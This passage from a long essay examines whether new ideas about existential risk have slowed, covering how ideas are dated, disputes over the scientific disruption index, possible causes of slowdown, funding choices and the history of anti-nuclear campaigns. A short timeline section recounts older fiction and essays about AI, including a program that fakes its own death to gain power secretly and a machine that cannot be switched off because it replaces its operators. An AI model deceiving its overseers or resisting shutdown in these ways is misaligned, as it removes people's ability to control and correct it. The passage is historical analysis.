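The conclusion is much older than the paper. The philosopher Nick Beckstead discussed "trajectory changes", lasting improvements that need not prevent a catastrophe, in his 2013 doctoral thesis. Bostrom had also conceded that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if possible futures varied continuously from bad to good. There is therefore a strong case that the conclusion is not new, but the paper's detailed argument against an all-or-nothing future adds to the earlier work. It is too soon to know whether the argument will change how donors spend their money.

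### Which kind of idea offers the best evidence

The case that new ideas have kept appearing is strongest for causal mechanisms. The vulnerable world hypothesis and the account of how institutions might stop needing people both changed what preventing a catastrophe would require, so they are more than new names for old ideas. Vulnerability and systemic risk are weaker examples, because a sceptic could dismiss them as borrowed concepts.

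The best single example of a new idea is still a hazard, mirror life. Biologists had known for decades that it might be possible, and some wanted to create it until a detailed argument changed their minds.

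## How to tell whether an idea is new

The danger of mirror life was a new idea in 2024 if ideas are dated from their first detailed argument, but it was 32 years old if the chemists' 1992 remark counts. People who think the major ideas came early and people who think new ones keep appearing often agree on the facts of a case like this but disagree about which date to use.

### Four dates for the same idea

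The first mention of an idea may be a passing remark or a scene in a novel. The first clear statement is precise enough for a reader to disagree with. The first full argument supports the idea with reasons or evidence and answers the obvious objections. An idea is widely adopted when most people in the field use it without explaining it.

Decades can separate these dates. Hans Moravec discussed brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, in *Mind Children* (1988). In a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that if people could copy emulated workers, the number of copies might grow until each earned barely enough to cover its running costs. The Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap to the technology in 2008, and Hanson described the resulting economy in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). When somebody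 suggested the book to Max Daniel as a major insight from after 2015, he agreed that the idea was major but not that it was new.

Patient philanthropy has a longer history. Franklin set an example in 1790, Frank Ramsey worked out the basic theory of how much to save for the future in 1928, and in 2011 Hanson wrote about donors who invest now and give later. By 2020 Philip Trammell had made a more exact argument in a paper. Most people are impatient and demand interest for waiting, so a donor who cares equally about people now and later earns interest for a delay they don't mind. Trammell knew of no earlier source for this point, but another forum member recalled effective altruists making it privately between 2008 and 2012. They had been discussing the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change that assumed almost no impatience. One critic had calculated that the same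 assumption would require people to save 97.5% of their income.

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a paper on cluelessness about long-run effects. A forum member thought the broad argument was more than a century old but called her version of it a novel and major reformulation. Daniel replied that the basic problem was already clear in a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik on choosing charities in an uncertain world.

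| Idea | First mention | First clear statement | First full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation and its economic effects | 1988 or earlier | 1994 | 2016 |
| Patient philanthropy | 1790, in practice | 2011 | About 2020 |
| Cluelessness | Perhaps over a century ago | 2013 | 2016 |

Some of these dates are debatable. For example, Hanson's 1994 essay could already count as a full argument. But if the dates are roughly right, all three ideas were first stated clearly in 2015 or earlier and first argued in full after 2015. Three disputed cases can't show how many new ideas there have been, but they do show that the number counted as new since 2015 can change from none to several depending on which date is used.

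The date of wide adoption is the least useful for measuring novelty, because it depends on publicity. It also doesn't always come last, since transhumanists were discussing brain emulation throughout the 1990s. Of the other dates, the first clear statement best shows whether people are still finding new ideas. The first full argument matters more to a donor deciding whether to fund research, because a passing remark gives people little reason to act.

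### A timeline of ideas about AI

In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser tried to date the main ideas about catastrophe from AI one at a time. He started with an 1863 essay in which Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine, and he found early dates for many ideas that sound recent. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to keep people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good explained that people might be unable to switch off a very intelligent machine because it could recommend its own operators, then replace them with robots. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret. Bostrom later named this kind of deception the "treacherous turn".

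Most of the timeline's thirteen entries are first mentions, and four rest at least partly on fiction. A stricter standard would move many of the dates by decades. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes the early ideas as purely speculative and dates more rigorous reasoning to the 2000s.

Even the first mention of an idea can be hard to find. Muehlhauser credited Good with the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and dated it to 1959, six years before Good used that name. He also noted that John von Neumann had come very close to it in 1949, and a reader then found a hint of it in Good's writing from 1951. Muehlhauser concluded that such ideas grow gradually as they pass from person to person, which would make any single date partly arbitrary.

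The trend in the timeline also depends on what counts as one idea. Ten of the thirteen entries are from the 1940s to the 1980s, an average of two per decade, which would suggest a flat trend. But some headings list several ideas, and counting those separately gives 21, with seven in the 1970s and only two in the 1980s, which would suggest a sharp decline.

Muehlhauser didn't fully explain why he stopped at 1993. He mentioned that many important new ideas came up on the Extropians mailing list, which transhumanists started in 1991, and that its members had agreed to keep the early discussions private. He also wrote that interest grew after 1993 "and thus the number of new ideas generated per decade rapidly increased". The word "thus" suggests that he inferred the increase from the growing interest and had not counted the ideas. He may well be right, but the two sides disagree about whether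 more activity brings more new ideas. Even if new ideas did surge in the 1990s, they could have slowed later.

### Why the dates mislead

People have had less time to recognise recent ideas. Suppose a field produces one major idea every year, and each takes seven years to be recognised. A survey in 2020 would find no major ideas after 2013, even though the field had not slowed down. In established sciences this delay may be growing. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) note in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* that the gap between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has lengthened. They take this as a sign that newer discoveries are less impressive, but the gap would also lengthen if more discoveries were waiting for a prize.

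Lost private discussions distort the dates in the other direction. If somebody on the Extropians list had an idea in 1994 and somebody else published it in 2014, the idea would look twenty years younger than it is. Nobody knows which period has lost more, but later work can be lost too. Daniel said in 2020 that some research existed only in unpublished Google documents.

In hindsight, people can also find precursors for almost any idea, because they recognise it in older texts that meant something vaguer. Alfred Korzybski argued in *The Manhood of Humanity* (1921) that wars break out because social institutions learn more slowly than physical science. A generous reader could call that the first general theory of existential risk, 81 years before Bostrom's paper. This bias makes recent years seem to have produced few new ideas, because a newly found precursor can only give an idea an earlier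 date.

Muehlhauser's timeline is open to the same bias. He labelled several old passages with terms that Bostrom and others invented later. He also said that his reading had turned up no good ideas that he had not already met elsewhere. That could mean later researchers had kept or rediscovered everything valuable, or that he mostly noticed early versions of ideas he already knew.

### The disruption index

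Citation data seem to offer a way to avoid these judgements. The disruption index, also called the CD index, measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its sources or together with them:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources, and *c* is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the work. If *a* is 45, *b* is 15 and *c* is 40, then D = (45 − 15) / (45 + 15 + 40) = 0.3. The index ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both the work and at least one of its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites the work but none of its sources.

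The index is based on the assumption that researchers stop citing old work once something better replaces it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA made Linus Pauling's rival model obsolete, and it scores 0.62 based on citations from its first five years. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22 because it built on theorems that physicists kept citing. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

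Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010, again using citations from the first five years. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. However, the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed. The average fell because the number of other papers grew greatly.

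### The dispute over missing references

A database error can give an ordinary paper the highest possible score. If the database lists no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are both zero, so D equals 1 as soon as anybody cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in Park's data. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of a chart, but the main analysis included them. Holst's team checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and 93 had some. Such errors are more common in older records, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. When the team removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline in disruptiveness among papers almost disappeared.

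Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 when they left out every work with no listed references. They also objected to the critics' database because about a fifth of the entries they could check weren't research articles. These entries included editorials, obituaries and books, among them 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books.

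Using the critics' own statistical model, Park and colleagues found a fall of 0.082, which they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the original falls of 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. The model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, so missing references may not explain the whole difference.

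*Nature*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. The criticism now had a milder title, claiming only that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said that the decline remains large. According to The Economist, the two sides also disagree about whether the critics reconstructed Park's original data properly. Missing references clearly inflated the early scores, but some decline probably remains.

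The growth of science may explain part of the remaining decline. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index tends to fall as researchers publish and cite more. When a paper cites more sources, later papers have more chances to cite one of them, which raises *b* and *c* even if the work is just as original. The Economist reports that the paper's reanalysis found a possible rise in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015.

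Some studies that don't rely on citation data have also found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline, including some based on the wording of patents or the similarity of car models. All three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper helped compile the list, and they have an obvious interest in the result. But the list includes exceptions, such as rising disruption in fetal surgery and in AI research after 2014.

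### Does the index measure new ideas?

Even with a perfect database, it would be unclear what the index measures. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that the index relies on the strong assumption that every citation shows knowledge passing from one paper to another. Citations made out of habit or to source a definition break that assumption.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) report odd results in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. A paper with only three citations can score 0.33, higher than the worked example above. When they ranked countries by the share of papers with a positive score, Iraq and Nigeria came first with 57.5% and 56%, far ahead of India (34.3%) and China (26.9%). They suspect that authors in some countries replace international references with local ones, which would raise the score without any breakthrough.

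Lin, Li and Wu (2025) interpret the index more favourably in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*. They find that it mainly shows whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of new answers to an old question, but a poor measure of new questions. For example, neither work on the danger of mirror life nor the first plans for feeding people without sunlight displaced an earlier account of the same problem.

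### Applying the index to existential-risk research

Nobody appears to have published a disruption study of existential-risk research. Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling, which shows which documents resemble each other but not which ones replaced their sources. Wu and colleagues' inventory includes subjects as narrow as Japanese woodblock prints, but apparently not this field. The nearest studies concern AI in general. For example, the University of Hong Kong's *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research* covers 16,202 conference papers from 2020 to 2024, few of which are likely to deal with catastrophe.

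Lin and colleagues have released scores for 49 million journal articles from 1800 to 2024. They calculated the scores from OpenAlex, the same catalogue that Jehn's team searched, so somebody could make a first attempt in an afternoon by matching the two datasets.

The results would be hard to trust, though. The scores cover only journal articles, so they leave out *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and every forum post. They could also be distorted by missing reference lists in OpenAlex, the kind of error at the centre of the dispute over Park's study. The field published so little in its early years that a few such errors could create a trend or hide one.

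The field's habit of citing Bostrom for definitions would also distort the score. Suppose the work with a score of 0.3 also cites his 2002 paper. If 900 later papers cite Bostrom but not the work, *c* rises from 40 to 940 and the score falls to 0.03, even though no fewer papers cite the work. Later papers that cite the work may also cite Bostrom for the same definition, which would raise *b* and lower the score further.

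A 2022 study of 175 fields, listed by Wu and colleagues, found that disruption is highest when a field is new and declines as it matures. A falling disruption score would therefore not show that existential-risk research in particular had run short of ideas. It would be more useful to compare its score with those of other fields of the same age.

### A better test

A more direct test would be to have people judge ideas without knowing when they appeared. Researchers could draw documents, including books, reports and forum posts, at random from each five-year period since 2000, because choosing well-known works would favour the early years. Assistants would then restate the main claims of each document in a sentence or two of plain modern English, leaving out names, dates and any term that reveals the period.

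Judges from inside and outside the field would rate how plausible each claim is and how much it would matter if true. They would also guess when each claim was made. If they guessed well, the attempt to hide the dates would have failed, and their existing opinions of each period could have influenced their ratings.

A separate team would look for precursors, spending the same number of hours on each claim and searching only the twenty years before it. Without that limit, the team would have more literature to search for later claims, and so more chances to find a precursor. To control for hindsight, the judges would see each supposed precursor mixed with unrelated passages from the same years and decide which, if any, made the same claim. The team would record the first mention, the first clear statement and the first full argument separately, so that readers could see whether the trend depends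 on which one is used.

The study should report both the share of documents that contain an important new idea and the estimated number of such ideas per period. If the share falls from 20% of 50 documents to 5% of 600, the number of new ideas triples from 10 to 30, even though any given document is only a quarter as likely to contain one.

The researchers would need to publish their rules before collecting any data, because a team that disliked its first result could otherwise redefine "important" or merge two ideas into one. Leibel and Bornmann (2024), in *Specification uncertainty*, warn that even the disruption index involves many hidden choices, and a study based on human judgement would involve more.

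Several problems would remain even with fixed rules. Experts would recognise longtermism or the vulnerable world hypothesis however well it was disguised, so the judges should include capable people who have never read the field's literature. Judges who all share one view of AI or ethics might mark down good ideas that rest on another view, as OscarD may have done with some of the essays on longtermism. The assistants could summarise a vague old remark as a precise claim its author never made, so someone else should check each summary against the original.

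The hardest problem is that major ideas are rare. If a study found ten in one period and five in the next, the difference could easily be luck, because a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. A study of a few hundred documents could therefore detect a collapse in new ideas, but probably not a gradual decline.

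## What could explain a slowdown in new ideas

Several people who answered Max Daniel believed that major new ideas about existential risk had become rarer. If they are right, the obvious explanation is that researchers have already found the easiest and most important ideas. OscarD listed this among three possible reasons why the essays on longtermism contained so few new ideas, and suggested that early effective altruists and the Future of Humanity Institute had picked "all the low-hanging fruit". But cautious academics, a small group of funders or too many papers could also slow a field down, and each would call for a different response.

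### Fewer ideas, or fewer ideas per researcher

Economists have a simple way of accounting for this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run economic growth as the product of the number of researchers and their productivity. For ideas, the same accounting gives:

ideas per year = researchers × ideas per researcher per year

Suppose 10 researchers produce 10 major ideas a year, and the field then triples to 30 researchers but still produces 10 ideas a year. Ideas have become harder to find, since each researcher now produces a third as many on average, but the field as a whole still produces as many as before.

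The best-known example in Bloom and colleagues' paper is the computer chip. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so progress continued only because companies hired many more of them. The paper reports the same rise in effort and fall in research productivity across various industries, products and firms.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the research, questions why proportional growth should be the benchmark for productivity. Going from one million transistors to two million is a single doubling, like going from 1,000 to 2,000, but it adds a thousand times as many transistors. Measured by transistors added, researchers might have become more productive. Existential-risk research has no natural unit for counting ideas, so nobody can say how much an idea like patient philanthropy should count relative to longtermism.

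Daniel asked whether anyone had found a major insight since 2015. The economists' results don't settle this, because they are about productivity (ideas per researcher) rather than total output. They do make a fall in productivity quite likely. If the number of researchers has grown even roughly as fast as the number of publications, the field would need to find many times more major ideas each year to keep the same number per researcher.

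### A pool of twenty ideas

The flow of new ideas can slow even if researchers stay as clever and hard-working as before, because fewer ideas remain to be found. Suppose a subject contains 20 major ideas and each year researchers find a fifth of those that remain. They would find 4 in the first year, then on average 3.2 in the second, 2.6 in the third and about 0.5 in the tenth, leaving about two.

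Adding people makes the decline come sooner. Suppose a second team of equal ability joins the first and finds a fifth of the ideas the first team misses. Together they find 36% of the remaining ideas each year, which is 7.2 in the first year but 1.9 in the fourth. One team working alone would find slightly more in its fourth year, because more ideas would be left.

New technology can add ideas to the pool. If an invention adds ten ideas at the end of the tenth year, the single team finds 2.4 in the eleventh, more than in any year since the third. Mirror life probably entered the pool this way, since few people had much reason to study its dangers until laboratories began trying to build mirror cells.

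Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares research to oil and music. People have worried since the mid-twentieth century that oil production would soon peak, but better technology and higher prices kept bringing new reserves within reach. Progressive rock produces less original music than it did in the 1970s, but newer genres such as hyperpop have made up for it. Each research topic could therefore run out of new ideas while the field as a whole keeps producing them.

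If exhaustion is the main cause, new ideas should be rarest in the oldest topics and more common wherever the technology or data are new, regardless of who does or funds the research. The record fits this fairly well. Lists of the best-known hazards have barely changed since 2002, while several of the better candidates for new ideas concern AI or synthetic biology.

In a comment on OscarD's essay, cb argued that the founding ideas are slightly overrated because they guide action only when combined with claims about the present world. Longtermism, for instance, is of little practical use unless people can foresee some long-run effects of their actions. OscarD replied that important considerations may still be easier to find in empirical research. Researchers could therefore have found nearly all the very abstract ideas and still have many facts left to discover that would change people's priorities.

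All this evidence is limited because nobody can see how many ideas remain. Discoveries also become rare when many ideas are left but everybody is looking in the same place.

### Careers that reward caution

The philosopher Adrian Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019) that modern science makes researchers look for ideas in the same place. He distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers work methodically through possibilities close to what they already believe, from "hot" ones, in which they jump to distant possibilities. For example, a cold searcher asked for the next number after 1, 3, 5 and 7 would say 9 and move on, while a hot searcher would also try rules that most people would never consider.

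He thinks scientists search cold mostly because of career pressures. They depend on their peers for grants and publications, and they usually have to state in grant applications what the research will achieve, which rules out open-ended exploration. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the jobs of everyone who works there. Young researchers have even less room for error, as only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students get a permanent university post. Research that crosses disciplines tends to appear in less prestigious journals, and a scientist who takes an unpopular idea seriously can lose a good reputation.

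Currie has no general objection to cold searching, which is often efficient, but he objects to it in the study of existential risk because the worst events have no precedents and involve many interacting systems. An extreme solar flare would disable satellites, for example, but the result would depend on how trade, health care and politics reacted at the same time. Researchers also don't know which other dangers they should include. Currie calls his own list of causes speculative, and Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, replies that the effects of creativity and caution on the health of a science are not yet well understood.

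If this explanation is right, new ideas should have become rarest in university departments and journals, and should still be common among people who don't need an academic career. Some evidence comes from science in general. Works in Progress cites research finding that when eminent life scientists die unexpectedly, newcomers enter their fields and produce unusually influential work. It also cites estimates that grant applications take up nearly half of scientists' time.

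Existential-risk research fits this explanation less well. Daniel's respondents saw few major insights, even though much of the research they had in mind came from privately funded institutes and internet forums, where these pressures are weaker. Competitive grants spread after the Second World War and were in place long before Bostrom's 2002 paper, so they could explain a later slowdown only if the field has since come to depend more on ordinary academic careers. That is plausible, since part of the field's early discussion took place on mailing lists, but nobody has measured it.

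OscarD mentions that academics publish slowly, so their ideas appear first in forum posts and working papers, as many of the best essays in the book did. This delay could make a book look stale even if the field has no fewer ideas.

### A narrow circle

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think existential-risk researchers have much the same starting points. They were insiders when they posted *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their criticism suggests an explanation for a slowdown, though they did not set out to give one. A community of cautious people can still explore widely if its members start from very different places, but these researchers may lack that variety.

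*Democratising Risk* describes a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach also narrows researchers' methods. In their view, researchers ask whether each hazard could kill everyone by itself, when they should ask how much it adds to the overall danger. Researchers also tend to assume that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, so they seldom study how to ban one.

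They think funding reinforces the pattern because a few very rich donors support much of the field. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given about $330 million for work on catastrophic risks, biosecurity and the dangers of AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Their proposed remedy is greater diversity, and they cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with theory and simulations that a diverse group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of individually stronger members. That result is about solving a given problem, and it is less clear that it applies to thinking of new problems.

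The chapter gives one measure of how little attention rival frameworks receive. In May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues on vulnerability and exposure had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's papers were older, at 19 and 8 years. Adjusting for age reduces the ratio of citations per paper from about 22 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The gap is still large, though some of it must come from authors who cite Bostrom only for a definition.

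In a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, mostly for fear of offending donors. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied that it was not, and some offered to fund more such criticism. One commenter thought the paper had met resistance because it took on too much at once and left out the obvious replies, such as the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Even if the funders are right, people who believe that criticism will lose them a grant may keep quiet.

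Outsiders should be able to find important ideas in old topics if narrowness is the cause, but few if those topics are exhausted. Work on vulnerability to familiar hazards such as volcanoes supports Cremer and Kemp's view, although it mostly borrowed its concepts. But narrowness doesn't easily explain a decline, because the founders, who supposedly had all the ideas, were a much smaller and more uniform group than today's researchers. Narrowness is a better explanation when combined with exhaustion, since a group with one outlook may have used up the ideas that are easy to see from that outlook.

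### Who joins, and what they join

Perhaps the newcomers are less able or less well trained. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that this accounts for a substantial part of the fall in research productivity across the economy. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so the average researcher becomes less able as the profession expands. They estimated the effect by combining a model of how people choose occupations with data on earnings. If they are right, this part of the decline will end when the profession stops expanding.

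A change in who does research can lower the average number of new ideas per researcher without lowering the total. Suppose 10 founders each have one major idea per decade, and 20 newcomers join with a tenth of an idea each. The average falls from 1 to 0.4, but the field now produces 12 ideas per decade instead of 10. Less productive newcomers therefore cannot explain a fall in total output unless they take up the founders' time or money.

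This explanation implies that the early researchers should be as inventive as ever. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published 17 years after his first paper on existential risk, is only one example. There seems to be no study of how the training or ability of existential-risk researchers has changed. The direction of any change isn't obvious, because a strange new subject may attract a few brilliant eccentrics and put off everybody else. The economic model also fits this field only loosely. In the version that Ekerdt and Wu (2026) set out in their appendix, an idea is a new patented product, which is very unlike an argument about the value of future generations.

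Able newcomers may also have fewer new ideas because they can join an established research programme, with supervisors, colleagues and funders who already understand it. The first researchers had no agendas to choose from and had to invent their own. If this is the cause, the number of people per programme should rise much faster than the number of programmes, and newcomers left to choose their own questions should do about as well as the founders did. The research on emergency food fits the first prediction, because most later papers build on two from 2015. Testing the second would require an experiment, such as giving some new researchers a year with no assigned topic.

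David Moss, replying to OscarD, suggested that people may be spending less time on such questions. He added that new ideas could fall by a larger proportion than the hours, since 100 hours of thought yield more when many others are discussing the same problems. Some of that time may have gone into campaigning. Nobody has published figures for the hours spent, but if he is right, ideas per hour should have stayed roughly level until the community became too small to sustain a lively discussion, and should recover if people return.

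### When a field has too many papers

Good ideas may also still appear but go unnoticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They propose that readers who face too many papers make sense of them by relating them to famous ones, so authors have to tie their work to those famous papers to get it published and read. They also think that new ideas interfere with one another when they arrive too fast, so none spreads far. They compare this to sand falling on a pile, where slowly falling grains can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but quickly falling grains cause many small slides that disrupt one another.

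Citation patterns fit this account. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year it is 0.74, so the same papers tend to stay at the top. New papers also become less likely to displace older ones as a subject grows, at least as measured by the disruption index, which has serious flaws.

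| Papers published per year | Share with a positive disruption score | Share in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The effect might come from age instead of size, because most fields grow as they get older. Chu and Evans tried to separate the two in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. They found that a tenfold increase in papers stabilises the ranking about as much as 15 years of ageing does, but they could not rule out that maturity is the underlying cause. They also found that the same authors cite famous papers more often as their field grows, so younger scientists' reading habits can't fully explain the change.

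Crowding is unlikely to be the main cause of a slowdown in existential-risk research, because the field is too small. It produced about 150 documents in 2023, far fewer than the 1,000 papers a year in the table's first row, so researchers' attachment to Bostrom's early papers must have other causes. If crowding were the problem, a careful reader should find many important ideas in recent papers that nobody cites. Crowding could have some effect in AI safety research, where the Emerging Technology Observatory's latest figures imply more than 9,000 articles a year.

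### Growing up

Many researchers would say that a slowdown is normal as a field matures. A new field begins with a few people making large claims, and once researchers accept some of them, the work divides into smaller questions for specialists. Moss made a version of this point when he suggested that recent research has been "paradigmatic", meaning that it is done within an accepted framework. Such research produces fewer exciting surprises than when people are still arguing about the framework.

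If this explanation is right, other fields should follow a similar course at the same age, and the small results should add up to better answers. Disruption scores tend to fall as fields mature, which roughly fits the first prediction. Whether small results add up to better answers varies by topic. Researchers know much more than they did in 2010 about how to feed people without sunlight, but it is hard to point to similar progress on whether faster economic growth makes humanity safer.

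Maturity and exhaustion are difficult to separate, because running out of big single insights may be what leads a field to divide its labour. In a maturing field, though, ten narrow studies together can change what people should do, while in an exhausted one they mostly confirm what people already thought. Together the two explanations fit the field's history better than the others do, because they require only that the field got older, whereas the explanations from caution and narrowness require those pressures to have grown.

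### What funders should do about it

A donor who believes new ideas are running out has a reason to cut spending on foundational research, meaning the philosophy and macrostrategy that produced the early insights. The size of the cut should depend on how much one more insight would be worth. Suppose a donor with $1 billion spends $1 million looking for a consideration that would make the rest of the money 20% more effective. With a 1% chance of success, the search is worth about $2 million (0.01 × 0.2 × $1 billion). If ideas become four times harder to find, the chance falls to 0.25%, the search is worth only $500,000, and the donor should stop. But if the new consideration could double the effectiveness of the money, the search is worth $2.5 million even at the lower odds.

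This is the argument for protecting foundational research through long periods with few results. OscarD compares it to not killing the golden goose, and adds that nobody knows where the next great contribution will come from and that pressure to be practical could stifle it. The argument is reasonable, but a donor can use it to justify almost any grant by imagining a large enough insight. *Democratising Risk* warns that expected-value calculations are least trustworthy when the probabilities are tiny and mostly guesswork, as they are here.

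OscarD also considers keeping the money but directing it more tightly. Funders would support philosophers who share their basic assumptions and want to guide action, or would give other researchers a precise question already known to matter. This would probably produce more useful papers, but it would be a mistake if Currie or Cremer and Kemp are right, because they blame the lack of ideas on fixed goals and shared assumptions. Currie points instead to grants for exploratory research and to journals that publish any sound result, and he wants safety nets for scientists whose risky projects fail. Cremer wants to break up the large funding bodies and pay for critical work. Chu and Evans, who are concerned about crowding, would reward scientists for writing fewer, deeper papers.

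These recommendations conflict, and there is too little evidence to choose one for the whole field. A reasonable donor might divide the money, giving most of it to well-defined questions and a smaller, steady share to people who don't share the donor's assumptions. The smaller share would also help test whether the old topics are exhausted, which would become much more likely if outsiders with freedom and time found nothing important in them.

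In October 2025 OscarD proposed that, if AI will soon be better than people at philosophy and economics, researchers should concentrate on questions that have to be settled before then and leave some others to future AI systems. OscarD would postpone most work on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes in a universe that may contain infinitely many people, because little that anyone does in the next few years depends on it. The ethics of creating, altering and deleting digital minds could be more urgent, since companies might create such minds before anyone has worked out how to treat them. The proposal makes sense for questions that can wait, provided people can judge the answers. They cannot check a moral argument by computer as they can a mathematical proof, so some people would still need to be good at philosophy.

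## How advocacy and public attention have changed

Campaigns against threats to humanity's survival began decades before existential-risk research, and they have grown and shrunk at different times from the research. Protest against nuclear weapons peaked around 1960 and again in the early 1980s, then faded as the Cold War ended. Since 2023, a new wave of campaigns has formed around AI. No single data series covers the whole period, so the evidence comes from crowd sizes, membership numbers, donations, press coverage and polls, which are hard to compare.

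### Scientists and marchers

Some of the scientists working on the atomic bomb began lobbying before anyone had used it. In June 1945, researchers in Chicago helped produce the Franck report, which predicted a dangerous arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. After the war, as Beard and Bronson recount, the scientists' movement divided its work between two organizations. The Federation of Atomic Scientists settled in Washington to be near politicians. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* stayed in Chicago to educate the public, because its founders thought politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure.

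Mass protest came later. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) started in 1958 and marched every Easter between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. In 1960 the closing rally drew between 60,000 and 100,000 people. Bertrand Russell helped found CND but soon worried that newspapers were getting used to it, so he helped set up the Committee of 100, whose members broke the law in ways the press was sure to report. He also wanted to counter the feeling that private citizens could do nothing about government policy. In the United States, Martin Luther King and other civil rights leaders treated disarmament and racial equality as one cause.

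The crowds thinned after 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

### The revival of the 1980s

The movement returned when NATO decided in December 1979 to station new American missiles in western Europe. CND's national membership grew from about 4,000 that year to about 100,000 in 1984. In June 1982 around a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in October 1983 hundreds of thousands marched in several European capitals.

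Carl Sagan and his colleagues made their findings on nuclear winter public at the end of October 1983, sixteen months after the New York rally, so the findings cannot have started this revival. They gave campaigners a new argument, that a country that struck first might destroy itself even if nobody fired back. CND was still growing in 1984, and the argument may have helped to recruit members, but so may the recent arrival of the first new missiles.

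Membership then fell to about 60,000 by 1991, when research on nuclear winter had already dwindled. Both declined as relations between the superpowers improved, so the simplest explanation is that campaigners and researchers were reacting to the same events. When Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, the mass movement they had worked alongside was long past its peak.

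Climate change was the next cause to bring large crowds onto the streets. Beard and Bronson trace the civil disobedience of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, to Russell's arguments for the Committee of 100.

### Why the Doomsday Clock is not a measure of advocacy

The Doomsday Clock is the only famous series that covers the whole period, but it shows how much danger the *Bulletin* thinks the world is in, not how alarmed the public is. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, designed it in 1947 to persuade citizens that they could prevent a catastrophe, so the Clock is also a piece of advocacy.

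The *Bulletin* moved the Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight to three in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The first Aldermaston march took place five years later. In 1984 the Clock stood at three minutes and the anti-nuclear movement was very large. Since 2020 the Clock has stood at 100 seconds or less, but far fewer people have marched against nuclear weapons than in 1984.

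If protesters help bring about a treaty, the danger falls and the Doomsday Clock moves back, as it did in 1991, when it was set to 17 minutes to midnight. Using that setting to measure advocacy would wrongly suggest that the campaigners had achieved nothing.

### Letters, protests and a change of course

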